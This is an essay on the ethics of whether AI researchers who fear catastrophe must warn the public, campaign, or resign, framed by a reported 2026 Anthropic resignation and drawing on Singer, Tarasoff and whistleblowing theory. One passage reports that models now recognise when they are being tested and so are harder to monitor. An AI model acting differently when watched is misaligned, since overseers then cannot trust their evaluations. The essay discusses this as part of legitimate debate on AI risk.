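# Whether researchers who believe catastrophe is likely have a duty to advocate publicly

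## The choice before a researcher who expects catastrophe

Some of the people who build artificial intelligence believe it could cause a catastrophe, meaning human extinction, a permanent loss of human control, or harm on a comparable scale. What this belief obliges them to do is a question of scientific and professional ethics. Engineers who find a fault in a bridge face a version of it, as do climate scientists deciding whether to campaign for lower emissions. The AI case is harder because there is no record of past catastrophes from which to estimate the odds, and because many of the people who fear the danger most earn their living at frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which build the most capable models.

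Much of the argument depends on distinguishing warning from advocacy. Warning means telling those at risk that a danger exists, how likely one thinks it is, and why. Advocacy means going further and trying to bring about a particular policy or decision.

### A resignation in September 2026

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X on the evening of Tuesday 8 September 2026 that he had resigned from Anthropic. One early report, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026), gives the day as Monday. Coxon had worked on pretraining, the stage at which a language model learns from a large body of text, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic.

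In seven posts, most of which NDTV quoted, Coxon accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence here means AI far more capable than people in almost every field, and it is self-improving if it does the research that produces its successor. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sound measured in the press admit to fear in private. He thought many people at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes, while those at Anthropic had, but felt they had to build superintelligence first because they expected no rival to behave responsibly.

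The thread drew far more views than earlier resignations had. Huamani (2026), in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, reported that it reached more than 100 million people overnight. The pseudonymous blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, put the opening post at 169 million views by 13 September, compared with 6 million for Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in May 2024 and about 1 million for Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026. A view on X means only that a post appeared on a screen, so these numbers don't show how many people read the whole thread or believed it.

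Critics quickly attacked Coxon's standing. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had worked in the industry for about three years but at Anthropic for only four months. Anthropic's staff don't own any of their shares outright until they have stayed six months, so by leaving two months early he gave up all his equity in the company. Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public, at a valuation that Nolan reported could approach $2 trillion. Giving up those shares is decent evidence that he meant what he wrote, but not that he was right. He kept his equity in OpenAI, so he still has a financial stake in one of the two companies he accused. Some of the attacks were false. Marcus (2026), himself a critic of extinction warnings, complained in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* of lies about how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic and of a thread that portrayed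 him, without real evidence, as a Democratic operative.

Coxon also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was worried about the future, because he said a company under pressure to race has to cut corners or skip steps in overseeing its models. He also left because the models were becoming harder to monitor, since they now recognise when someone is testing them. The interview's headline calls him a whistleblower, which fits him loosely. Whistleblowers usually reveal a wrong that their employer has hidden, whereas Coxon reported what his colleagues believed and where he thought competition would take them.

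The episode was unusual because current employees publicly agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend), replied to Coxon's post about what AI developers believe in less than an hour and a half, according to the timestamps in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. NDTV also reported that he thought the risk from present models was low. He feared a superintelligence that arises when AI systems improve themselves.

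Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that more senior employees are more concerned. Anna Wang, a member of Anthropic's technical staff who previously worked at Google DeepMind, said that Coxon's view was common among her peers and that there was not yet a viable scientific plan for the risks of self-improving AI.

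Others outside the companies agreed. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (Constantin, 2026, *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*), said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said on BBC Newsnight that 10% was a reasonable estimate of the chance of extinction.

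All this is good evidence of what people at the companies think, but much weaker evidence that they are right. The people who replied were self-selected, several of them work in the same building, and Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate for an unprecedented event. Surveys of AI researchers had found similar fears years earlier, but plenty of serious researchers put the probability far lower, and some put it at effectively zero, as The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* pointed out. Marcus sensibly separated the two questions, rejecting the idea that AI will kill everyone by 2030 while still valuing the thread for what it revealed about thinking inside OpenAI and Anthropic.

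The bluntest dismissal came from Emil Michael, the Defense Department's chief technology officer, who told a defence industry conference on 10 September that it was easy to get caught in a "doom loop" about mass unemployment and the destruction of humanity. According to Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026), he thought the free market, cooperation across the industry and engagement with government could mitigate the harms. Michael was hardly neutral about Anthropic. He had helped lead the Pentagon's failed negotiations with the company over safeguards on military use of its models. The Pentagon had then declared Anthropic a threat to its supply chain, and the two sides were in court.

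### Five acts under one name

People who praised Coxon for speaking out, and people who blamed his colleagues for not doing so sooner, used "speaking out" to refer to at least five different acts.

The least demanding option is to answer truthfully when asked. If a reporter or a relative asks a researcher whether AI could kill everyone, she says what she thinks. She can decline to answer and still be honest, but she cannot give a reassuring answer that she does not believe. Coxon's remark about executives who choose milder words for the press is a complaint about such answers, at least if the milder words misled listeners about what the executives thought. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a few days later in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) that "for too long the industry lied" about AI's risks. Coxon's interview is a small example of answering truthfully, since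 he admitted that he had seen no compromise on safety even though this did not help his case.

Volunteering a belief means stating it when nobody has asked, as Hubinger did. The audience can be small. A researcher who tells her team over lunch that she puts the chance of extinction at one in ten has volunteered her belief, even if nobody else learns of it.

If the danger is extinction, everyone is at risk, so a full warning has to reach the public and say how likely the speaker thinks extinction is and why. Coxon and Hubinger gave such a warning between them. Coxon had the audience but gave no probability of his own, while Hubinger gave one and based it on the lack of a plan. The Wall Street Journal ran an exclusive quoting Coxon 18 minutes before his thread appeared, which paddo reads as an ordinary press embargo. Someone who sincerely wants to warn the public has good reason to contact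 a newspaper first, though some sceptics took the timing as a sign of bad faith.

Campaigning for a policy is a form of advocacy, and Coxon did only a little of it. He wrote that preventing a global race "may require costly actions such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities", and he urged researchers at the labs to call for different conditions instead of quietly carrying on with their work. An AI reporter at Fortune (2026) complained that this still left the public not knowing what to do. Others had gone further, including the more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies who signed a letter in July asking for the means to slow AI development. Senator Bernie Sanders, who agreed with Coxon, promised a bill to pause development and ban superintelligence.

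Amodei's response is the clearest sign that agreeing with a warning does not mean agreeing on a policy. He told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and he told CBS that "we need to slow down". Yet in an essay published the same weekend, he wrote that pacing AI development did not mean halting the training of models. paddo concludes from this that the dispute is about who stays in control and was never about the danger. That may be too cynical, because two people can agree about a danger and honestly disagree about whether a ban would reduce it, though Amodei does run a company that a ban would hurt.

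A researcher can also quit. Coxon left the industry, while Hubinger stayed in his job and said much the same thing about the danger. The Next Web treats their choices as opposite responses to the same argument, that if a careful company stops, a careless one takes the lead. Quitting differs in kind from the other four acts because it need not involve telling anyone anything. A researcher can resign, cite family reasons and never mention AI risk again, changing only her own contribution to the work.

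### Permission, duty and going beyond duty

Moral philosophers separate several things that one might mean by saying that a researcher "should" do any of this.

An act is permissible if doing it is not wrong. Coxon was free to resign, but that alone doesn't settle whether he was also free to stay. Some disputes are only about whether an act is permissible. Critics who think scientists should keep out of politics hold that campaigning is wrong for a scientist, and a defender can answer them by showing that it is permissible, without showing that anyone has to do it.

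A pro tanto duty is a real duty that other considerations can outweigh. Someone who has promised to meet a friend and passes a road accident on the way has a pro tanto duty to keep the promise and a weightier one to stop and help. Her promise still counts if she stops, so she owes the friend a call and an explanation. A researcher at an AI company can easily have several such duties at once: to tell people of a danger to their lives, to keep the confidences she agreed to keep, and to avoid frightening millions of people over something she may have misjudged.

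A duty all things considered is one that remains after a researcher has weighed every relevant consideration. If she ignores such a duty, she does wrong unless she has an excuse. Much of the discussion of researchers' obligations treats a pro tanto duty as if it were a duty all things considered. It is fairly easy to show that the danger of catastrophe gives a researcher *some* duty to speak, and most people would probably agree, but it is hard to show that this duty outweighs the considerations against it.

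Philosophers call good acts that go beyond duty supererogatory. Such acts deserve praise, but nobody does wrong by leaving them undone, usually because they demand too much of the person. Giving up one's equity seems to be an example. Drake Thomas, another member of Anthropic's technical staff, wrote in one of the posts Zeteo collected that he would give up his equity for a 1% better chance that humanity survives. One can admire that and still hold that colleagues who would keep their shares are doing nothing wrong.

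The argument that public advocacy asks too much of researchers has limits. How much someone can be obliged to sacrifice depends partly on what is at stake, and these researchers believe that everyone's life is at stake. An AI researcher with savings and other job offers may find it hard to argue that resigning is too much to ask if she also says her field has a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone.

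A duty can also depend on an optional choice. A researcher might be free to say nothing in public but still have a duty, if she does speak, to give her real probability of catastrophe and the reasons behind it, because being free to stay silent does not entitle her to mislead people.

### Why one duty does not bring the next

A duty to do one of the five acts does not establish a duty to do the next. If a researcher must answer truthfully when asked, that is because deceiving people is wrong. Silence usually deceives nobody, so a duty to volunteer her belief needs another ground, perhaps that people in danger have a claim to know about it. Even if she accepts that duty and tells her managers and colleagues, whether she also owes the public a warning depends partly on whether the public can act on it, and whether she can add anything to what a hundred million people saw on their phones in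 a single night.

The argument for a duty to campaign lacks a different premise, that researchers know which policies would work. A researcher may be able to describe the danger better than almost anyone and still be no better than an attentive voter at choosing a remedy. Someone can know how to train a model without knowing whether a ban on improving models would hold, or whether China would observe it.

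Quitting is a separate choice from advocacy, not its most demanding form. A researcher who concludes that her own work makes catastrophe more likely has a strong reason to stop doing it, even if she has no duty to warn anyone. Another researcher may have a duty to warn and still have good reason to stay, because her job is to make the models safer or because people listen to her while she holds it.

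The reverse inference also fails, because an argument that scientists should not campaign does not weaken the case for warning people, and it certainly does not justify giving a false answer to a direct question.

A strict consequentialist, who holds that the right act is whichever has the best results, can object that a single duty, to lower the chance of catastrophe, lies behind all five acts. Even then, the researcher has to estimate the effect of each act separately, and those effects could easily differ. Her warning might persuade legislators to act, while her resignation might only lead to her being replaced by someone less worried about catastrophe.

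A researcher facing this decision first has to settle where a duty to warn could come from, and how likely the danger and how useful the warning must be before that duty applies. She then has to deal with the scientific norms that seem to forbid advocacy, which limit the influence of private interest on claims to knowledge and separate what science shows from what politics decides. Finally, she has to choose a role, the words to use, and whether to speak from inside a company or leave.

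## Where a duty to warn could come from

Few people dispute that scientists should keep out of morally dubious work. *What Is the Social Responsibility of Climate Scientists?* treats this as a limit on what scientists may do, and asks whether they must also alert the public to threats. A duty to warn is harder to establish, because a researcher who says nothing has usually done nothing to anyone. Philosophers, judges and professional bodies have offered at least four grounds for one: we must rescue people when we easily can, some jobs carry responsibility for public safety, people who help create a danger owe something to those it threatens, and people exposed to a risk have a claim to know about it.

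These grounds don't all apply to the same people, so it helps to test each one on three researchers who think an AI catastrophe is fairly likely: an academic with no tie to any AI company, a safety researcher at a frontier company, and a capabilities researcher at the same company, whose job is to make its models more powerful.

### Rescue

In November 1971, when at least nine million refugees from East Bengal were destitute, the philosopher Peter Singer wrote what became the classic argument for a duty to help strangers. It was published in 1972, and Giving What We Can hosts the full text as *Famine, Affluence and Morality, by Peter Singer*. Singer wrote that someone who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning ought to wade in, since muddy clothes are insignificant beside a death. He gave two versions of the principle behind this. The strong version, which he thought correct,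 says we must prevent bad things whenever we can do so without giving up anything of comparable moral importance. The moderate version says we must prevent very bad things when we can do so without giving up anything morally significant.

Even the moderate version yields a duty to warn, given two more premises:

1. Anyone who can help to prevent something very bad, without sacrificing anything morally significant, ought to do so.
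2. A catastrophe would be very bad, and the researcher's warning would help to prevent it.
3. She can give the warning without sacrificing anything morally significant.
4. So she ought to give it.

Most of the difficulty is in the second premise. Singer thought the facts about famine were beyond dispute, so people didn't need an expert assessment before taking sides. He accepted that some other public questions do need one, and the chance of an AI catastrophe is plainly among them. In a later postscript he added that we have no obligation to give aid that is unlikely to work. A researcher who doubts that anyone would listen can therefore accept Singer's position and still say nothing, unless the stakes are so high that even a small chance of success would be worth the effort.

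If the premises do hold, they hold for all three researchers, because Singer gave no weight to how far away the victims are or how many other people could help. The academic cannot excuse herself by saying she has never worked on a frontier model.

Many people find this too sweeping. A narrower test appeared the same year in *The Ethical Investor* (1972), in which John Simon, Charles Powers and Jon Gunnemann asked when a university that owns shares in a company should act against the harm the company does. They called part of their answer the Kew Gardens principle, after the part of New York where a man murdered Kitty Genovese in 1964, supposedly while 38 neighbours looked on and did nothing. The principle doesn't depend on that story, and in *The Kitty Genovese Murder and the Social Psychology of Helping*, Manning, Levine and Collins found no evidence in archive material that there were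 38 witnesses, that they saw the murder or that they stayed inactive.

The Kew Gardens principle sets four criteria for a duty to help. Someone must be in need, and a graver need makes the duty stronger. The potential helper must have proximity, which depends less on distance than on whether she knows, or ought to know, of the danger. She must be able to help without too great a sacrifice. And she must be something like the last resort, meaning that nobody else is likely to step in.

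If the researchers are right about the danger, the need is about as great as it could be. Proximity strengthens the case for a duty on the two company researchers, who can see models and test results before outsiders do. Capability is harder to judge, because the academic can speak without asking a press office but has less to report. All three could argue that they are not the last resort, and so have no duty to speak, since many of their colleagues had already spoken by the autumn of 2026.

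W. Leslie Peat counted this among the book's major weaknesses in his law journal review, *The University Portfolio and Social Responsibility* (Peat, 1973). He complained that the Kew Gardens comparison was only a metaphor and that the book paid too little attention to who had actually caused the harm. He paraphrased the principle as a duty to do whatever one can when nobody else will act, however futile it looks. That is uncharitable, because an effort that is bound to fail can't rescue anyone. But he was right that one victim on one street is a poor model for harm throughout an industry.

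Some countries have made rescue a legal duty. Friedland (2015), in *Sustainability, Public Health, and the Corporate Duty to Assist*, describes the French offence of failing to assist a person in danger, which carries up to five years in prison and a fine of €75,000. It applies when a bystander knows someone is in danger and can help or call for help without endangering anyone. Quebec's 1975 charter imposes a similar duty but accepts any other "valid reason" for not acting. Most of the English-speaking world has not imposed such a duty. In American common law, a bystander generally has no duty even to shout to a blind man who is about to step in front of a car.

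These laws deal with emergencies, and a forecast about the next ten years isn't obviously one. But Friedland argues that companies must also help with dangers due at any time from next year to about a century from now, in proportion to how uniquely placed they are to help without undue risk to themselves. Applied to individuals, this standard gives the safety researcher a stronger duty to help than the academic, at least if she has seen evidence that few others have.

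### Responsibility for public safety

On 27 October 1969, Prosenjit Poddar killed Tatiana Tarasoff. Two months earlier, according to her parents, he had told Lawrence Moore, his psychologist at the University of California, that he was going to do it. Moore asked the campus police to detain him. They held Poddar briefly, thought he was rational and let him go, and Moore's superior directed that no one take further action to confine him. Nobody warned Tarasoff, who was in Brazil for the summer, or her parents.

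The parents sued, and in 1974 California's highest court held that a therapist in Moore's position had a duty to warn. The court then reheard the case and, in *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (Supreme Court of California, 1976), replaced this with a broader duty to use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the circumstances, a therapist might have to warn the victim, tell someone likely to pass the warning on, call the police or take some other step. The court held that the parents could sue on the ground that Moore had broken this duty, but it did not find that he had.

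An argument for AI researchers could run like this:

1. A professional who has a special relationship with a source of danger, and who judges that it seriously threatens other people, must take reasonable care to protect them.
2. An AI researcher has such a relationship with the models she works on, or with the company that builds them.
3. She judges that they seriously threaten other people.
4. So she must take reasonable care to protect those people, which may mean warning them.

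The judges' treatment of uncertainty and confidentiality supports this argument. The American Psychiatric Association and other professional societies told them that therapists cannot reliably predict violence and are more often wrong than right. The judges accepted that prediction was difficult and asked only for the skill and care ordinary in the profession. They called the risk of unnecessary warnings "a reasonable price to pay for the lives of possible victims". They also held that confidentiality must give way where disclosure is essential to avert danger to others, though the therapist should disclose no more than necessary. The standard of ordinary skill is harder to apply to AI researchers. A court can ask what a competent psychologist would have concluded about Poddar, but AI forecasting has no such standard, so nobody can yet say what a competent forecaster would conclude about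 superintelligence.

The academic probably doesn't have this duty, since the court required more than knowledge of a danger. The campus police also knew about Poddar, but the court held that they had no duty to warn because they had no special relationship with him or with Tarasoff. The safety researcher is much more like the therapist, since her job is to examine the models for danger and the public has little choice but to rely on people like her. The capabilities researcher also works closely with the models, though judging their dangers may not be part of her job.

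It matters more that Tarasoff was one identifiable woman. The same court considered a vaguer threat in *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (Supreme Court of California, 1980). The county had released a juvenile offender on temporary leave, knowing that he had said he would kill a young child in the neighbourhood but not which one. Within 24 hours he murdered a boy who lived a few doors from his mother's house. The majority held that the county had no duty to warn of nonspecific threats against nonspecific victims. One reason, according to LexPlug's summary of the case, was that a "cacophony of warnings" would do no good. California later passed a statute requiring a "reasonably identifiable" victim, and a judge in *Barry v. Turek* relied on *Thompson* to conclude that belonging to a large group of possible targets was not enough.

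Read literally, these rulings exclude any legal duty to warn about AI, because the possible targets are all of humanity. They are less convincing as a guide to morality. It would be very strange if researchers had a duty to warn about a threat to one named person but not about a threat to everyone. Judges restrict legal duties partly because liability could otherwise be unlimited, but that is no reason for an individual researcher to think she has no moral duty.

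Justice Tobriner, who had written the 1976 *Tarasoff* opinion, thought the majority in *Thompson* had misread it. His dissent said that a doctor must warn a patient whose medicine makes driving dangerous, and that it would be absurd to limit that duty to cases where the doctor could identify the endangered motorists and pedestrians in advance. His example is a better model for AI than *Tarasoff* itself, because the doctor can't identify the people at risk and instead warns the driver, who can stop driving.

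Tarasoff could have avoided Poddar had she known of the danger, but a person who learns that AI might kill everyone can't escape the danger on her own. A warning protects her only if enough people act together or someone with authority acts. The 1976 duty to protect therefore fits AI better than the 1974 duty to warn. But it also weakens the argument for speaking to the public in particular. If researchers owe people protection, an hour with a regulator might do more to fulfill that duty than a post with a hundred million views.

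Professional codes also support a duty to warn. The code of the US National Society of Professional Engineers requires engineers to hold the safety, health and welfare of the public paramount. If someone overrules their judgement in a way that endangers life or property, they must notify their employer or client and any other appropriate authority. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society for computing professionals, tells its members in its 2018 code to report signs of risk that might result in harm. If their leaders do nothing, whistleblowing may be necessary, though the code cautions that capricious or misguided reports can themselves do harm. In Britain, the Engineering Council's *Guidance to whistleblowing* describes an ethical responsibility to act on a "material and unmanaged" risk that adversely affects others.

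The word "unmanaged" seems to suit Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, although the company could answer that it employs him to manage that risk. The codes have little force, because nobody needs an engineer's licence to train a language model and a researcher can have a long career without joining the ACM. They work better as evidence of what people already expect from technical professionals than as an independent source of the duty. They also direct members to employers and authorities first, and none of the clauses above calls for campaigning for a law.

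### Helping to create the danger

Researchers at AI companies whose own work adds to the danger may owe more than the bystander at the pond, who did not push the child in. Philosophers have mostly discussed this as a question about whistleblowers.

In the early 1980s, Richard De George held that an employee may go public if her company's product or policy will do serious and considerable harm, she has told her immediate superior, and she has then tried every other channel inside the company without success. She is *obliged* to go public only if she also has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable and impartial observer, and good reason to think that going public will bring the necessary change, with a chance of success that is worth the risk to herself.

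By these standards, a company researcher who has argued her case internally is usually free to warn the public but seldom obliged to, because no document would convince every reasonable observer that AI is likely to kill everyone. They have looked at the arguments for years and still disagree. But De George's demand for evidence makes more sense for an accusation than for an opinion. A researcher who says only that she is frightened, and why, accuses nobody of hiding anything and might not reveal any company secrets.

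Michael Davis thought the whole approach mistaken. In "Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing" (1996), he pointed out that real whistleblowers seldom prevent the harm and often suffer far more than we would ask of a passing rescuer. He based the duty on complicity instead of rescue. On his theory, a voluntary member of a legitimate organisation must reveal what she knows from her work if she believes that the organisation is doing something seriously wrong and that her work will contribute to the wrong if she keeps quiet. Both beliefs must be justified and true, but she does not have to expect to succeed.

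Adapted to AI, the argument is:

1. Someone whose work contributes to a serious wrong must stop contributing, or do what she can to put it right.
2. It is seriously wrong to expose everyone to a substantial risk of catastrophe without their agreement.
3. The researcher's company is doing this, and her work contributes to it.
4. So she must stop contributing, or do what she can to put it right, which includes telling people about the risk.

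Davis requires the beliefs to be true, but nobody can confirm a prediction of extinction in time to act on it. That matters less if imposing the risk is itself wrong. A drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone has still wronged the people on the road. The third premise is easier to attack. Executives who think a rival would build the same systems less carefully will say that their company lowers the total risk, and if they are right about the rival, the argument against their staff is much weaker.

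A duty based on complicity applies differently to the three researchers. The capabilities researcher contributes to the danger directly. The safety researcher may reduce it, though her work can also make a model fit to sell and so help pay for the next one. The academic contributes little unless company engineers use the methods she publishes, so complicity gives her almost no reason to speak.

In May 2023, many AI researchers and executives signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, published by the research group fast.ai, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) asked whether the signatories were living up to the statement. They wrote that if the signatories thought existing AI systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the industry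 leaders among them should immediately shut down their data centres and hand everything over to national governments, and the researchers should call for existing systems to be eliminated instead of trying to make them safe.

The challenge applied only to people who thought runaway AI was near. Lazar and colleagues believed that most signatories thought it was some way off and would need a scientific advance that nobody could anticipate. They advised those people instead to give more weight to the harms AI was already doing. By 2026 the condition was closer to being met, since Coxon's fears were about the end of the decade and Christiano's were about the very near term. Whether the challenge applies to Hubinger, who worried more about self-improving systems than present ones, depends on how soon self-improving systems arrive.

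The usual reply is that people who stay can reduce the risk, through safety research or by influencing what their company does. "The Ethical Investor," a letter to The Harvard Crimson about Harvard's shares in Gulf, defended a similar position. Its writer, who co-wrote the book of the same name, argued that people meet their moral responsibilities by finding effective ways to reduce harm, and that trying to avoid contamination is futile anyway.

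This is a decent defence of the safety researcher. It is much weaker for the capabilities researcher, whose influence would have to outweigh the effects of her own work. Singer thought campaigning for famine relief might matter more than giving, but he doubted that preaching what one does not practise would be very effective. The capabilities researcher's warnings could easily be ineffective for the same reason. Even if the reply justifies staying at the company, it justifies staying quiet there only if speaking out would take away the influence that justifies staying.

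*The Ethical Investor* also bears on the complaint that no company can afford to stop alone. It holds companies to a "moral minimum", under which they must avoid and correct the injuries they cause but have no general duty to do good. Peat applies this to an industry in which every firm pollutes and any firm that cleaned up would lose business. Even if no firm can stop by itself, each can be faulted for failing to encourage action across the industry. If AI is like this, then when people say that a race leaves their company no choice, their own argument gives them a reason to push for rules that bind every company in the race.

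### The claim to know

Suppose that a warning would change nothing, that no professional code applies, and that the researcher has never contributed to a dangerous model. People might still be entitled to hear what she thinks, much as a patient with an incurable illness is entitled to the diagnosis. The argument is short:

1. People have a claim to know about serious risks that others impose on them, and to have a say in whether to run those risks.
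2. They cannot have that say unless someone who understands the risk tells them about it.
3. So those who understand the risk owe it to them to explain it.

AI companies and the executives who speak for them owe the public an explanation first, because they impose the risk. A safety researcher owes one too when she knows something the public can't learn elsewhere. A capabilities researcher owes one for the same reason, and also because she helps impose the risk. An academic doesn't impose the risk, so if she owes the public an explanation, it is probably because the public pays for universities and gives academics unusual freedom, partly in return for hearing what they find.

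Scientists have appealed to something like this claim before. In June 1945, a committee led by James Franck at the Chicago laboratory of the atomic bomb project sent a report to the US Secretary of War. Its members claimed no authority on national or international policy, but wrote that they were a small group of citizens who knew of a grave danger unknown to the rest of mankind. They opposed a surprise nuclear attack on Japan and proposed first showing the bomb to international observers in an uninhabited place. The United States bombed Hiroshima eight weeks later. The report was advocacy as well as a warning, since it argued for a particular decision. But wartime secrecy kept the committee from telling the people at risk, so the report is a precedent for warning those in power rather than the public.

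Bertrand Russell presented the Russell-Einstein Manifesto in London on 9 July 1955. Its eleven signatories included Albert Einstein, who had signed it shortly before his death. The manifesto publicly warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race and urged governments to settle their disputes peacefully. The signatories wrote that they were speaking as human beings, not as members of a nation or creed, and reported that the experts who knew most were the most gloomy. In 2026, Samuel Marks made a similar remark about senior AI staff. In both cases, learning more about the subject may have made people more afraid, but people who were already afraid may also have studied it harder.

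The climate scientist Michael Mann revived the argument in a *New York Times* article in January 2014, writing that it was no longer acceptable for scientists to remain on the sidelines. He argued that if they did, people with short-term interests would fill the vacuum, and that keeping quiet about so grave a threat would be "an abrogation of our responsibility to society". He had been more reticent in 2003. Physics Today's *Climatologist Michael Mann* (2014) quotes his account of a Senate hearing that year, where he declined to comment on a policy question because he was not a specialist in public policy.

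One of Mann's two reasons is a prediction that when scientists are silent, others will fill the vacuum and mislead the public. It belongs with the argument from rescue. The other, a responsibility to society, would remain even if nobody misled the public. In the excerpts Mann chose for his post *If You See Something, Say Something* (2014), he based this responsibility partly on citizenship. He pointed out that the Department of Homeland Security had urged citizens to report anything dangerous, and that scientists are citizens too.

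This argument is harder to apply to AI, because climate scientists overwhelmingly agree that people are warming the planet, whereas AI researchers do not agree that catastrophe is likely. Donald Brown, who agreed with Mann in a comment under the post, compared a silent scientist to someone who knows that a runaway train is heading for a bus full of people, but he added that the duty is strongest when the vast majority of scientists agree about the danger. The public also has a claim to know that AI researchers disagree. A researcher who gives her own estimate of 10% without mentioning that well-informed colleagues put the risk near zero has told people less than they need. Those colleagues have the same reason to explain why they aren't worried.

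The public's claim to have a say goes further than its claim to know. Lazar and colleagues pressed for a say in 2023, although they disliked alarming the public with ambiguous projections. They wanted someone to ask whether a democratic majority anywhere wanted such systems at all. A researcher can support that demand without telling people how to answer. The claim to know differs from the other grounds for a duty to warn because it gives her a reason to inform people but no particular reason to tell them what to choose.

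The grounds therefore support different acts, even when their premises are true. Researchers should answer truthfully even if none of these grounds holds, because lying is wrong.

| Ground | Volunteering the belief | Warning the public | Campaigning | Quitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue | Yes, to anyone who can act on it | If it would lower the risk | If she has good reason to think the policy would work | If it would lower the risk |
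| Responsibility for public safety | Yes, to her employer first | If employer and authorities fail to act | No | Only if staying means approving unsafe work |
| Helping to create the danger | Yes | Yes | Perhaps, for limits on the whole industry | Yes, unless her work lowers the risk |
| The claim to know | Yes | Yes | No | No |

### What the duty costs

One objection to a duty to warn is that it is too demanding. Singer accepted that, given the state of the world, his strong principle would require people to work full time to relieve suffering and to give until another gift would hurt them as much as it helped others. A researcher who applied it to AI might have to abandon everything else she cares about and campaign until she was exhausted. Giving What We Can, whose founders were inspired by Singer's essay, cautions that taking the pond example too literally can lead to guilt and then to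 doing nothing.

Singer discussed a related worry from the philosophers Henry Sidgwick and J. O. Urmson. If a moral code asks more than ordinary people can manage, they may stop obeying even the parts they can. He replied that this affects only what we should demand of others, not what we ought to do ourselves. I think the worry deserves more weight in the AI case than he gave it.

If researchers believe that admitting they fear extinction commits them to resigning, some will find it easier not to admit the fear, perhaps even to themselves.

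Whether personal sacrifice excuses silence also depends on where the duty comes from. It can excuse a failure to rescue, but it seldom excuses doing harm. A factory owner who is poisoning a river isn't justified in continuing because stopping would ruin him. If the argument from complicity is sound, the capabilities researcher is in roughly the same position, and losing her salary and shares is a weak excuse. The safety researcher has a better one, because she may be reducing the harm and could lose the job that lets her do so. The academic has little excuse of this kind, since saying what she believes might only take an afternoon and lose her some standing among sceptical colleagues.

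### When others have already warned

The other objection is that the duty lapses once people have heard the warning. The climate scientist Judith Curry replied to Mann along these lines in *Mann on advocacy and responsibility* (Curry, 2014). She wrote that policymakers had heard the consensus position "loud and clear" for two decades, and she doubted that a lack of activism by scientists explained why so little policy had followed. Mann had just called her Senate testimony anti-science, but her argument doesn't depend on that dispute.

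Singer denied that the presence of other people lessens a duty. A bystander who sees others standing idle around the pond must still rescue the child. But Singer also wrote that people who give after many others have given are in different circumstances, and need give only what is still required. With famine relief, that is more money. But once everyone at the pond has turned to look, another shout adds nothing, even though the child is still in the water. A researcher who accepts the duty of rescue therefore can't treat it as finished just because Coxon's thread reached a hundred million people, and she may have to do something more useful than repeat the warning.

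On a rival view of rescue, when many people could help, the responsibility belongs to the whole group until a fair procedure divides it. Each person then owes her share, and perhaps has a reason to do more if others fail to do theirs. *If You See Something, Say Something…More* (Mann and Peacock, 2015) likewise describes a collective obligation on scientists to communicate what their work implies. A few good communicators could meet such an obligation for everyone. But AI researchers have no procedure for choosing them, so a researcher who stays silent because she expects others to speak is guessing that they will.

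Later speakers can also add evidence. Marks and Wang made it harder to dismiss Coxon as one disaffected employee by backing him, and Hubinger supplied the probability that Coxon had left out. The tenth colleague to agree adds less than the first, and by the hundredth the public has probably learned all it can from the number who agree.

A duty to warn that comes from complicity doesn't lapse once others have spoken, because a capabilities researcher's work adds as much to the danger after a thousand warnings as it did before the first. A duty that comes from the public's claim to know doesn't lapse either if the researcher has something of her own to report. If a safety researcher has seen a worrying test result that her company has not published, the public still doesn't know about it, however many of her colleagues have said they are afraid.

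## How likely the danger and how useful the warning must be

Every ground for a duty to warn depends on the researcher being roughly right about the danger, and the argument from rescue also depends on her warning doing some good. She can be sincere and still be wrong about both. Before she tells millions of people that they may die, she ought to check her belief at least as carefully as she would a surprising result in her own work.

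### Testing the belief

She can start by writing down what she expects to happen and by when, because "catastrophe" alone is too vague. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes within five years if nothing much changed. The study's examples of a catastrophe were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and Hurricane Katrina cost more than $100 billion. Because the estimates include disasters of that size, they aren't directly comparable to Hubinger's 10% for extinction within a decade, though they sound far more alarming.

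Writers can misstate a forecast's dates just as easily. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) correctly quotes Hubinger's figure as applying to the next decade, but a few paragraphs later describes it as the chance that AI destroys humanity by 2030. A 10% risk over ten years is about 1% a year. The same risk by 2030 is more than twice that each year, and people have much less time to do anything about it.

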